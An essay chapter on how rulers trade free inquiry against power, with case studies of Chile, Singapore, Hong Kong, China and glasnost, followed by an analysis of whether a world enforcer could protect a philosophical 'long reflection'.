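In Nazi Germany, a scientist's protection could depend on one powerful man. In 1937 an SS newspaper attacked the physicist Werner Heisenberg as a "white Jew" for defending modern physics. According to David Cassidy's biography *Uncertainty* (1992), Heisenberg's mother passed a letter from him to the mother of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. After a long investigation, Himmler decided that Germany needed to keep Heisenberg and stopped the attacks. Himmler also advised Heisenberg to separate scientists' results from their personal and political views when he lectured. This let Heisenberg teach relativity as long as he did not defend Einstein.

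Soviet authorities rejected cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience" in the early 1950s. Mathematicians from the atomic project helped to rehabilitate it a few years later, and its supporters then proposed national computer networks and a more scientific way of running the state. In 1969 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the Central Committee that information systems were only an aid and that making decisions remained the Party's work. Here too, the scientists could continue their research, but it gave them no share in those decisions.

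Even so, by giving physicists privileges, rulers unintentionally protected some critics. Holloway, whom Peierls quotes in The New York Review of Books, says that the bomb "helped to protect a small element of civil society". That element included Andrei Sakharov, who devised a key idea for the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1968 he published an essay abroad that called for running politics, the economy and the arts by the scientific method, by which he meant studying the facts and discussing them openly and without prejudice. The government removed him from weapons work that year, but he kept his seat in the Academy of Sciences and went on criticizing the government until January 1980, when it exiled him to the closed city of Gorky after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan.

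## States that freed markets and restricted speech

Sakharov had to publish his essay abroad because the Soviet state, which was also his employer, owned every legal press in the country. The economist Milton Friedman argued in his 1961 essay *Capitalism and Freedom* that critics are safer where presses and jobs are in private hands. If he was right, a ruler who frees markets to raise output also helps his critics, whether he wants to or not. Several rulers have freed markets while keeping tight control of speech, and their countries' experience shows how much freer markets helped critics.

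### What Friedman, Hayek and Lipset expected

Friedman thought that political power tends to collect in a few hands, since a country cannot easily have two presidents, while economic power can spread among any number of millionaires. Where there are many private employers, a critic who loses a government job can work for one of them. In another essay, he added that a paper merchant in a free market does not know whether his paper will go to a communist newspaper or to its opponents. He concluded that capitalism is necessary for political freedom but does not guarantee it. Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia, for example, had mostly private economies but were not free.

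Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that democracy is possible only under capitalism. But Kapás and Czeglédi point out in *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders* that Hayek also described economic freedom as an unplanned by-product of political freedom, and that neither he nor Friedman clearly explained which freedom causes the other.

In 1959, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer, more urban and better educated countries were more often democratic. He argued that growth helps democracy by enlarging the middle class and making people more tolerant of opponents. In a later essay, *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited*, he warned that governments that defy supply and demand will neither develop nor establish lasting democracy.

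If capitalism is necessary for political freedom but doesn't guarantee it, a ruler can free markets and still jail editors. Such a ruler has more reason to worry about Lipset's prediction, and about a stronger claim that Friedman made after the Cold War. In *Economic Freedom, Human Freedom, Political Freedom* (1991), Friedman said that the prosperity free markets brought to Chile and China had made people there want political freedom too.

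The statistical studies mostly test the weaker claim, that political freedom requires economic freedom. Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, used data on up to 123 countries going back to 1970 and found relatively few cases of high political freedom without high economic freedom, and fewer over time. Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024), in *You have nothing to lose but your chains?*, looked for countries that kept political liberties while the state owned the economy, and found only temporary ones, such as Belarus and Ukraine during their transitions from communism. These results suggest that a democracy would put its political liberties at risk by nationalizing the whole economy, but they provide little evidence about whether a dictator who privatizes would have to allow more political freedom.

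The evidence on whether freer markets lead to freer speech and politics is mixed. Bjørnskov (2018), in *The Hayek–Friedman Hypothesis on the Press*, found that gains in economic freedom between 1993 and 2011 tended to precede gains in press freedom, mainly in countries that opened their markets. But in those years much of Eastern Europe was preparing to join the European Union, which demanded both open markets and civil liberties. Kapás and Czeglédi describe an earlier study of 78 countries that found higher income led to political freedom but economic freedom did not.

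Kapás and Czeglédi suggest that results are mixed because, in most societies, a ruling group keeps the peace by reserving profitable businesses for powerful people who might otherwise fight. This group may benefit from developing markets that it can still control. On this account, economic freedom helps preserve political freedom where anyone can already start a company or a party, but does not create it elsewhere. Their data on 130 countries from 1970 to 2005 support this. If they are right, a ruler can free much of the economy without bringing about the political freedom that Friedman expected to follow.

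### Chile under Pinochet

Chile fits Friedman's account best. General Augusto Pinochet overthrew the elected Marxist president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973. He dissolved Congress, banned political parties and closed left-wing newspapers. Official commissions later counted about 3,200 people whom his government had killed or made to disappear.

Friedman says the officers did not like markets and first tried to run the economy themselves. When inflation kept rising, they turned to a group of economists trained at the University of Chicago. Caldwell and Montes (2014), in *Friedrich Hayek and his Visits to Chile*, trace this group to a 1956 contract between Chicago's economists and the Catholic University in Santiago. The new policymakers freed most prices, sold hundreds of state companies and cut the average tariff from about 100% to 10% by 1979.

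Under Pinochet, Chile's output fell by about 13% in 1975 and again by about 14% in 1982, though Friedman's 1991 lecture described a single temporary recession and called the results spectacular. Income per person grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1990. From 1990 to 1998, under elected governments that kept most of the market policies, the economy as a whole grew by about 7% a year. Some of that growth was probably a delayed benefit of Pinochet's reforms, but the return of opposition parties and newspapers did not stop it.

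Pinochet also gave up output that he could have taxed. He appointed military officers to run the universities, who expelled students and dismissed staff. The regime closed the Institute of Sociology at the University of Concepción and a centre at the University of Chile known for Marxist economics. It also cut places for new students nationwide from about 47,000 in 1973 to about 33,000 in 1980. In *Chile's Missing Students* (2020), Bautista, González and colleagues found that people who reached college age just after the coup were much less likely to attend university. They had worse economic outcomes throughout their lives, and their children were also less likely to go to university.

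The regime wanted to cut public spending, which could explain the lost university places without any fear of students. Its choice of departments is better evidence of that fear, since it closed sociology departments while giving Chicago-trained economists control of the treasury. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would expect this from a ruler who regards higher education as a coordination good.

Private money protected some critics, as Friedman had predicted. In 1976 a group of economists left the Catholic University and founded an independent research institute, CIEPLAN, which criticized the government's policies. Its head, Alejandro Foxley, became finance minister in 1990. But foreign foundations, which the institute relied on, and the Catholic Church, which sheltered other dismissed scholars, did much more for these critics than Chile's own capitalists did.

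The end of the regime is harder to credit to prosperity. Mass protests began in 1983, after the second slump. The 1980 constitution required a referendum in 1988 on whether Pinochet should stay for another eight years, and about 55% voted "No". He left the presidency in 1990 but commanded the army until 1998, and he could accept defeat partly because he kept this power. The small model of a ruler's tolerance omits this possibility by assuming that a ruler gets nothing after he falls.

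### Singapore

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, and under it the country has become richer than almost any democracy. The party welcomed foreign companies, abolished most tariffs and gave investors reliable courts. Income per person rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $90,000 in 2024, slightly more than in the United States. In 2025 the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, ranked Singapore's economy the freest in the world, while Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for journalists, ranked the country 123rd of 180 for press freedom.

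Woodruff imagined a country that protects private property and forbids people to denounce it, and Singapore comes fairly close. The government detained the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh without trial from 1966 to 1989. A 1974 law gave it a say over who could hold the controlling shares in a newspaper. Singapore's leaders have won large defamation awards against opponents, including J. B. Jeyaretnam, who went bankrupt and lost his seat in parliament.

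The Singapore government's treatment of foreign newspapers shows that a ruler can keep useful news available while punishing the newspaper that publishes it. In 1987, during a dispute over an article, the government cut the permitted circulation of the *Asian Wall Street Journal* from about 5,000 copies to 400. It then changed the law to let others copy restricted publications without the advertisements. Bankers could still read the financial news, but the newspaper lost income from readers and advertisers.

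Singapore is a serious exception to Lipset's prediction but less of an exception to Friedman's argument than its ranking suggests. The state owns most of the land, controls several of the largest companies and built the flats where about four fifths of residents live. Before the 1997 election, Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong warned that districts that elected the opposition would wait longest for housing improvements. The government held both economic and political power, which is what Friedman feared, although taxes and tariffs were low.

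Singapore holds real elections, and the ruling party won about 66% of the vote in 2025. Many citizens probably support it because it has governed well. Singapore is therefore a poor guide for rulers who could not win such a vote, and nobody knows how much speech the party could have allowed without losing power.

### Hong Kong before and after 2020

Hong Kong led Friedman to revise his theory. Under British rule it had very free markets, and on his visits he saw no sign that speech or the press was suppressed, but its people could not choose their government. He therefore distinguished political freedom from what he called human freedom, which includes free speech. He thought human freedom was more extensive wherever markets played a large part. He did not mention that the colonial government suspended three pro-communist newspapers during riots in 1967.

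China took over in 1997 and promised to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged for fifty years. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law on 30 June 2020. Police arrested the publisher Jimmy Lai that August. In 2021 the authorities froze his controlling stake in the company that published *Apple Daily*, and then the newspaper's accounts. It could no longer pay its staff and closed that June. A court convicted Lai of sedition and of conspiring with foreign forces in December 2025.

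Rankings of economic freedom and press freedom moved very differently over these years. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, scores economic freedom on factors such as taxes, tariffs, inflation, business rules and the legal system, using data about two years old.

| Edition | Economic freedom (Fraser) | Economic freedom (Heritage) | Press freedom (Reporters Without Borders) |
|---|---|---|---|
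| 2002 | 1st | 1st | 18th |
| 2019 | 1st | 1st | 73rd |
| 2020 | 1st | 2nd | 80th |
| 2021 | 1st | not ranked | 80th |
| 2022 | 1st | not ranked | 148th |
| 2023 | 2nd | not ranked | 140th |
| 2024 | 1st | not ranked | 135th |
| 2025 | 1st | not ranked | 140th |

Reporters Without Borders changed its method in 2022, so Hong Kong's fall of 68 places in one year probably exaggerates the loss of press freedom. Heritage stopped ranking Hong Kong in 2021 because it thought Beijing now controlled the city's economic policy. Still, by Fraser's measure, Hong Kong remained the world's freest economy after its government destroyed the city's main opposition newspaper.

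Hong Kong's government closed Jimmy Lai's newspaper by freezing its money more than four years before a court convicted him under the security law. An index of economic freedom hardly registers this, because it averages over a whole economy. Investors in Hong Kong have apparently concluded that they are safe if they stay out of politics. In 2025 companies raised more money from new share listings on the city's stock exchange than on any other single exchange.

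Hong Kong's economy shrank by more than 6% in 2020 and shrank again in 2022, but the pandemic and China's property slump make it impossible to say how much the security law contributed. Emigration is easier to link to the law. By the end of 2024, more than 150,000 people had moved to Britain on a visa created in response to it, many of them educated workers with children. Their departure cost Hong Kong tax revenue but also removed some of the people most likely to protest.

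### China since 1978

China is the most important case because it is large and its government depended less on foreign protection than Singapore's or Hong Kong's did. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let farming families sell part of their crops, opened coastal zones to foreign investors and gradually allowed private companies. Milton Friedman visited China in 1980 and urged its leaders to free their markets, with Hong Kong as the model, according to Law & Liberty's *Milton Friedman's Work*. They took only part of his advice, and the state still owns the largest banks.

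Deng limited speech from the beginning. In 1979 a court sentenced Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had put up a poster demanding democracy, to 15 years in prison. The next year the government amended the constitution to remove the right to put up such posters. In June 1989 the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, to end the protests centred on Tiananmen Square.

China's economy grew by more than 9% a year on average in the four decades after 1978, and income per person increased more than twentyfold. The killings of 1989 had little lasting effect on growth. It fell to about 4% in 1989 and 1990, partly because the government was already fighting inflation, but reached 14% in 1992. Annual foreign investment rose from about $3.4 billion in 1989 to $27.5 billion in 1993. This is hard to reconcile with Farber's argument that investors look to rights for reassurance, since they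 seem to have judged Deng by his economic policy.

Friedman traced the 1989 protests to the success of market reforms in farming. This is doubtful, because most protesters were students and city dwellers, many of them angry about corruption and about prices that had risen by almost a fifth in 1988.

Lipset's theory led the Stanford economist Henry Rowen to a more precise prediction in 1996, that China would be rich enough to become a democracy around 2015. He was roughly right about income. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China had reached by about 2010 the income level South Korea had in 1987, when mass protests forced South Korea's rulers to accept free elections. But in 2015 China was arresting its human rights lawyers. In *Modernization* (1997), Przeworski and Limongi had instead found that wealth helps democracies survive but does little to bring down dictatorships.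 South Korea and Taiwan fit Lipset's theory better, while China and Singapore fit theirs.

### Research without free speech

In a censored country, growth from building factories is easier to explain than leadership in science. Friedman compared science to a free market in which researchers exchange information because both sides gain. If that exchange depends on free speech in general, China, which scores below 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of academic freedom, should have stayed behind in science.

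China now leads the United States on several measures of research and invention. The Nature Index, which counts contributions to leading natural science and medical journals, credited China with about 32,000 articles published in 2024 and the United States with about 22,000. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute counts highly cited papers in 64 important technologies, such as batteries and advanced aircraft engines. The United States led in 60 of them between 2003 and 2007, but China led in 57 between 2019 and 2023. Chinese applicants also filed about 70,000 international patent applications in 2024, compared with about 54,000 from the United States.

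China's patent and citation counts need some correction. Local governments long paid companies to file patents, and Chinese applicants seek protection abroad for fewer than a tenth of their inventions. Chinese researchers also cite one another unusually often. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) adjusts for this, which lowers China to fourth place in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany but still far ahead of most free countries.

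Artificial intelligence offers a test that does not depend on citations. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the best publicly available closed models, which were all American. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American downloadable model was 177 days behind. The full gap may be larger, because these figures leave out models that companies keep private. Even so, three months is a very short lag for a country whose regulations require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

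The political scientist Jennifer Lind explains results like these in *Autocracy 2.0* (2025). She starts from what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, in which a ruler must choose between reforms that bring growth and restrictions that keep him in power. Lind thinks China achieved some of both through what she calls smart authoritarianism. The government allows universities, private companies, some private media and civic groups but supervises them, and it prefers targeted repression to mass terror. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, Lind says Chinese leaders learned much of this from Singapore, whose founding leader, Lee Kuan Yew, visited China several times to advise them.

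In Lind's account, the ruler knowingly gives up some growth. She says Xi Jinping adopts policies that harm the economy because he is not trying to maximize it. The small model has the same trade-off, but in her account a ruler can loosen his control by degrees and in chosen places. She also notes that the Soviet Union competed with the United States despite being at best a middle-income country. A ruler who mainly wants power abroad may therefore need less innovation than one who wants his people to be rich.

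Her claim that this repression is mild is open to question. Bequelin (2026), in *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, points to the mass detentions in Xinjiang, which the United Nations has said may amount to crimes against humanity, and to Minxin Pei's argument that surveillance now stops protests before they start. Bequelin also doubts that one formula explains China's rise. China had cheap labour when world trade was expanding, a huge home market and a large diaspora of entrepreneurs, and its development resembles that of its Asian neighbours, democratic or not.

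### Borrowed ideas and delayed losses

Defenders of free speech can answer that China has been improving on ideas from freer countries. Lind partly agrees, saying that China is stronger at process innovation, or making things better and more cheaply, than at invention. For example, researchers at the University of Texas developed the key material for lithium iron phosphate batteries in the 1990s, and Chinese companies now make nearly all such batteries. American companies also say that Chinese AI laboratories train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that its gains came mainly from its own designs, and notes that its K3.1 Pro model improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying.

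Foreign training is another part of the answer. By 2019 more than 700,000 Chinese students a year were leaving to study abroad, and many of the country's senior scientists trained in the United States. China seems to be growing less dependent on foreign training. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people credited on papers by DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Those people may still have had teachers and textbooks from abroad.

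Both replies imply that a ruler can use what free speech produces in other countries without allowing free speech in his own. This works well for him only while those countries remain free and willing to share.

Harm that takes years to appear is the hardest to assess. In Italy the damage from Church censorship built up over generations, and many of China's leading scientists trained in the 1990s and 2000s, before Xi tightened control. As Bequelin notes, Lind accepts that Xi's preoccupation with security has begun to produce the familiar problems of autocracies that stifle innovation. In October 2020 the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they had stopped his company Ant from selling about $35 billion of shares. Other founders may have learned to keep quiet or to start smaller companies.

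The one-child policy may be a larger example. China's leaders adopted it in 1980, partly on the advice of missile scientists who had made population forecasts, and kept it until 2015. The population began to shrink in 2022. Birth rates have fallen at least as far in South Korea and Taiwan without such a policy, so its long-run effect on births may be small, though it led to forced abortions and a shortage of girls. Chinese demographers argued for years that it should be repealed, but the government was free to ignore them, as it was with other criticism that the censors left up.

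China's record is strong evidence that a ruler can get world-class chemistry and engineering without free speech about politics, but not that the same is true of other subjects. Tsinghua University in Beijing has some of the world's best engineering departments. In 2019 it suspended Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who had published essays criticizing Xi's removal of presidential term limits, and dismissed him the following year.

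### What rulers learned from glasnost

Mikhail Gorbachev's starting position fit Olson's theory. When he became Soviet leader in 1985, the economy was barely growing and officials were blocking his attempts to repair it. In June 1986 he told a group of writers that the country had no opposition party, so it could check itself only through criticism and glasnost, or openness. He wanted journalists to expose the officials obstructing him, much as a ruler does in Lorentzen's model.

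The criticism spread beyond officials. The government stopped jamming the BBC's Russian broadcasts in 1987, and within two years magazines were printing banned novels and accounts of Stalin's prison camps. The weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* reached a circulation of about 33 million in 1990. Historians and activists publicized the secret 1939 agreement in which Stalin and Hitler had divided Eastern Europe. This undermined Moscow's right to rule the Baltic states, because it showed that they had not joined the Soviet Union freely. On the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, about two million people formed a human chain across the three states.

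Soviet output fell slightly in 1990 and by more than a tenth in 1991, despite Gorbachev's policy of openness. He resigned that December, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

Glasnost was only one cause of the Soviet collapse. Gorbachev also held competitive elections, let the budget deficit grow, loosened control of state companies without freeing prices, and was mostly unwilling to use force. He could not simply have copied Deng's reforms, because only about a fifth of Soviet workers were on farms. In China, about 70% of workers were in farming in 1978, and many of them produced more once they could sell their crops. But glasnost did make it much easier for people in different republics to discover that they shared grievances.

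Other communist rulers acted early to restrict speech. East Germany banned the Soviet magazine *Sputnik* in 1988, and Cuba banned it in 1989 together with *Moscow News*. Vietnam, which had begun freeing its markets in 1986, briefly encouraged writers to speak out and then reversed course. In 1990 its Communist Party removed Tran Xuan Bach from the leadership after he called for political pluralism, but it continued the market reforms.

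The Chinese Communist Party studied the Soviet collapse for years. According to David Shambaugh's *China's Communist Party* (2008), its scholars blamed a stagnant economy and a rigid, privileged elite as well as Gorbachev's reforms, and these findings gave the party reasons to keep adapting. Xi Jinping has stressed the loss of ideological control. In a speech soon after he took power in 2012, he said the Soviet party fell because its beliefs had wavered and nobody was man enough to resist. A party directive of April 2013, known as Document Number Nine, ordered officials to oppose Western ideas of press freedom and critical accounts of the party's history.

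These rulers are too certain that openness destroys regimes. Erich Honecker in East Germany and Nicolae Ceausescu in Romania rejected glasnost, and both fell in 1989, two years before Gorbachev. Honecker had depended on Soviet troops who would no longer fight for him, but Ceausescu had no Soviet troops in his country and censored its newspapers until he fell.

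## Whether an enforcer would protect a long reflection

Most of the rulers in these cases tolerated inquiry because it brought them other things they wanted, such as a bomb, a bigger harvest or the name of a corrupt governor. A long reflection would bring a ruler few such benefits, and its supporters want it to continue until people have good answers, even if that takes thousands of years. Somebody may have to protect it by force, and anyone with the power to do so could also end it.

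### What Ord and MacAskill propose

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea of a long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020) as part of a plan for humanity. People would first reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential) to a low level and keep it there. They would then take time to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards start building it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he put the existential risk this century at about one in six and said the reflection could last as long as it needed to.

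Ord's book suggests a long reflection of centuries or more. The philosopher William MacAskill gave much larger figures in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). In one he imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggests perhaps a million years. He considers even these periods short, because humanity might survive for billions of years.

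The main reason to wait is that people have often been wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the idea, adds that if people had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls the danger value lock-in, in which the values that guide the world stop changing. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and shares of resources could all be locked in within the century.

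Neither philosopher wants everyone else to stop work. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance and expects life and most kinds of progress to go on. He repeated this in a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, writing that only radical steps would have to wait, such as settling the galaxy or building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He would also be cautious about giving the reflection a formal structure, because it might get stuck and people made moral progress over the last three thousand years without one.

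### Why someone may have to enforce it

A single group, such as a government or company, could end a long reflection by taking an irreversible step on its own. If the chance that any group does so is one in 1,000 each year, the chance that none does for a thousand years is only about 37%. To raise that to 90%, people would have to reduce the yearly chance to about one in 9,500.

A reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could stop such acts without a totalitarian world government. MichaelA replied that this is much the same problem as keeping existential risk low, so a humanity that had reached a long reflection would probably have some good ideas about it. That is reasonable, but it leaves open who would be the reflection's enforcer, a body with enough force to protect it from anyone who would end it early. The enforcer might be a world government, an alliance of states or an inspectorate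 with troops.

MacAskill accepts that the reflection needs some protection of this kind. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) quotes MacAskill's "lock-in paradox", that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill suggests, among other measures, international laws to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a power able to limit competition between nations might itself lock in values, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

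Hanson (2021) had made a broader objection a year earlier in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He points out that many small choices can add up within a few decades to a change that would be enormously difficult to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government. People would grow used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

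In the 2026 discussion, Ord called this an attack on a straw man, because he and MacAskill would delay only a few radical choices. A short list would make enforcement easier. The enforcer could inspect launch sites and large computing centres and leave families and ordinary firms alone. But it would still have to forbid some research, because once someone knows how to build a forbidden machine, there may be little work left to do. It would also have to decide what to do about someone who argues in print that the ban is a mistake. Spinoza would protect her as long as she obeyed the ban and argued without anger. An enforcer might fear that her essay would persuade somebody to break the ban, and could suppress the essay in the name of the reflection.

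### What an interest in revenue would protect

Olson's ruler protects his subjects because he takes a share of what they produce. A philosopher who spends thirty years studying whether happiness is the only good produces almost nothing to tax. In the small model, the ruler allows a liberty only if it raises output by more than d / (r + p), where d is the added risk, r is his discount rate and p is his existing risk. If the gain in output is zero, an enforcer that cares only about revenue and power will refuse any inquiry that adds to its risk. It has no reason to forbid or defend harmless inquiry.

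The gain is probably a little above zero, because an enforcer that leaves people alone saves the cost of censoring them. China's internet censors and paid commenters made up less than a thousandth of the country's workforce, so suppose the saving is worth 0.1% of output. A ruler with r and p both at 5% would then accept an added risk of losing power of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. The more patient and secure ruler, with r at 2% and p at 1%, would accept only up to about 1 in 33,000. An enforcer might accept the risk from a debate about the nature of pleasure, but probably not from one about whether anyone has the right to police the world.

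A ruler's stake in output also gives him a reason to end the reflection early, because he could then tax people who settled other planets. For the patient ruler just described, income that starts in a thousand years is worth less than a trillionth of the same income starting now. It would keep more than half its value only if r and p together came to less than 0.07% a year. MacAskill can call 10,000 years short because he hardly discounts the future.

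An enforcer with that much patience would be very intolerant, because it would value its future power so highly. For a gain of 0.1%, it would refuse any inquiry that added more than about a one-in-1.4-million chance per year of losing that power. The patience that would make it willing to wait for the answer would also give it more to lose from people who might remove it.

Another difficulty is that the reflection has no fixed end. Ord says people can act before finishing the whole inquiry, as long as they are confident enough about the broad shape of what they want. But somebody has to decide when they are confident enough. If the enforcer decides, and its power lasts only as long as the reflection does, it can keep its power by prolonging the reflection. It could allow debate on every question except whether the reflection has gone on too long, much as Chinese officials choose the topics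 for public deliberation.

The reflection may also conclude that the enforcer should give up power. An enforcer that expected a comfortable retirement would object less. If retirement were worth 90% as much as ruling, the enforcer would allow a liberty that raised output by only a tenth as much as it would otherwise require. But an enforcer that gave up its weapons would have to trust its successors to keep their promises. If it kept its weapons, as Pinochet kept command of the army, it would not have fully given up power.

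Even a tolerant enforcer would need tolerant successors. If each leader served for twenty years, a thousand-year reflection would need fifty of them. If each had a 98% chance of leaving critics alone, the chance that all fifty would do so is about 36%. One intolerant leader would not necessarily end the reflection, since Kant felt free to write about religion again after Frederick William II died. But a leader who used the enforcer's power to make his own views permanent would end it for good.

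### A secure or curious enforcer

Kant's secure ruler suggests a more hopeful answer. An enforcer that is almost perfectly safe loses almost nothing by allowing criticism, if criticism only makes an existing risk worse. Suppose the very patient enforcer has a one-in-a-million chance of losing power each year. If criticism raises that chance by 40%, it adds 0.4 in a million, which is within the enforcer's limit of about 0.7 in a million.

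The historical record gives only weak support to the idea that secure rulers are more tolerant, since freedoms have tended to shrink the longer a leader stays in office. An enforcer's soldiers and inspectors could also read the arguments against the ban on settling space, and if they came to believe it was wrong, they might stop enforcing it. An army cannot remove that danger, which would make even a secure enforcer less tolerant of criticism.

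If the enforcer were safe even from doubts among its own staff, it could let anyone say anything. But the reflection might not decide anything, because no argument could remove the enforcer unless its leaders agreed to go. If people concluded after five hundred years of debate that it had no right to rule, they could publish that conclusion, but its leaders could stay in power.

The enforcer might also protect argument because it wants to look legitimate. Its claim to rule would rest on protecting the reflection, so closing the debate would damage that claim. This would be a real protection if the enforcer depended on other people's approval, for example because many states paid for its troops. But a fully secure enforcer would not need approval, so it is hard to rely on both its security and its wish to look legitimate. An enforcer could also keep up appearances at little expense by funding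 famous philosophers and ignoring their arguments. Similar prestige helped to protect Sakharov for years, while less famous Soviet dissidents went to labour camps.

An enforcer that sincerely wanted to know what is good would be much more promising. Rulers have spent heavily on temples and observatories that brought in no revenue. If the patient and secure ruler valued the inquiry as much as 5% of his revenue, he would accept an added risk of about one in 670 a year, compared with one in 33,000 when he cared only about saving the cost of censors. He would then probably tolerate most philosophy, but he would still suppress an opposition movement that raised his annual risk by two percentage points.

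These figures may underestimate a sincere enforcer, because they treat its fall from power as a total loss. An enforcer that cared more about the right outcome than about its own power would want to step down if the reflection showed that it should. It would also have a reason not to frighten anyone. Scholars who feared it would say that its rule was justified whether or not this was true, so it could learn nothing from them. This is the best argument that a single enforcer could protect a long reflection, and it does not depend on revenue.

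But a ruler can sincerely want the truth and still think he already has it, as Frederick William II apparently did. MacAskill himself said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that good moral arguments influence what people believe, but only weakly. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, adds that people are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are, and are easily manipulated by flattery and plausible arguments. This is a particular risk for an enforcer's leaders, who would hear more flattery than almost anyone.

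One response is to fix the enforcer's values at the start. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's view that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". This would help with the problem of successors, but no one knows how to do it. The essay objects that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. An enforcer with exploratory values might protect every opinion and still imprison a woman for trying to settle another planet now because she believed it was her duty.

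### Europe's rival rulers

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that thinkers in early modern Europe could often protect themselves, whatever their ruler's character, by moving to a rival state when their own turned against their ideas. Europe's rulers could not agree on whom to silence, and some competed for famous scholars. Learned people read one another's work across borders, so a writer who fled to a small state could still reach readers throughout Europe.

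In 1723 Frederick the Great's father gave the philosopher Christian Wolff 48 hours to leave Prussia or hang. Wolff took a post at Marburg, in another German state, and Frederick brought him back in 1740. Jean-Jacques Rousseau fled France in 1762, found that Geneva had condemned him too, and settled in Neuchâtel, which Frederick ruled. Hobbes, who wanted a single sovereign to examine every book, wrote *Leviathan* in Paris. The book offended the royalists exiled there, and he returned to England.

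An idea is more likely to be allowed somewhere if there are several rival rulers. If each of ten rulers independently has an 80% chance of suppressing an idea, the chance that at least one allows it is about 89%, compared with 20% under a single ruler. The advantage shrinks if rulers share prejudices. For example, Michael Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, and the Protestants of Geneva burned him that October.

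An enforcer that covered the whole world would close this escape, and it would have less reason to treat scholars well because it could not lose them to a rival. A ruler with rivals has to consider who will gain from the people he drives out. Germany's dismissal of Jewish chemists, for example, helped American industry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports a related objection from the political theorist Michael Walzer, that a world government would destroy the social pluralism that animates human life.

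The enforcer could preserve most of this pluralism if it controlled only irreversible acts and let separate states make their own rules about speech. MacAskill seems to want something like this, since his book recommends more cultural and political diversity. A philosopher whose views on marriage offended one state could then move to another. But moving would not protect someone who criticized the enforcer or argued for a technology it had banned, because the enforcer would have power in every state.

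The rivalry between states that sheltered Wolff and Rousseau is also much of the reason for having an enforcer. Europe's competing states fought one another almost constantly, and competing states today might race to build the things the reflection is supposed to delay. A stronger enforcer would make such a race less likely but would leave its critics with fewer places to go. Nobody seems to have shown how much force would prevent the race while still leaving critics somewhere safe.

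### Open societies as a long reflection

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think people should not make this trade. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets and democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, and that the long reflection sounds liberal but might not be in practice. Liberal societies produce economic growth, which transforms them. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. People who wanted to spend those centuries preparing for such a change would first have to block it. Goldstein and Salib ask whether that would mean banning AI development and space settlement.

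Alternatively, they say, the reflection may already be happening. People in democracies have argued for centuries about what is valuable and have kept revising their conclusions. In that case, it is unclear what new process supporters of a long reflection are proposing.

Goldstein and Salib also explain why open societies might be good at this. Voters don't need to know which policy is best. They only need to see that things are going badly, and they can then remove the government without bloodshed. This matters more if future rulers could live for a very long time. People may also avoid arguments that threaten their values, but this makes it harder to spread those values. A preacher who wants converts has to talk to people who may convert him, and if he retreats to the desert, his ideas may die with him. Goldstein and Salib say this favours moral progress if open exchange tends to spread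 true ideas and not just catchy ones. An enforcer with no rivals could avoid unwelcome arguments without putting the survival of its own values at risk in this way.

They illustrate the gamble with a small group of people with good morals who seize power. If the group has a 20% chance of success and would then achieve half of the best possible value, seizing power is worth 10% of that value on average, much less than a liberal society that is certain to achieve 45%. The figures are invented, and someone who thought liberal societies had a large chance of destroying themselves would choose different ones. But the example shows that a supporter of an enforcer has to count the chance of getting a bad one.

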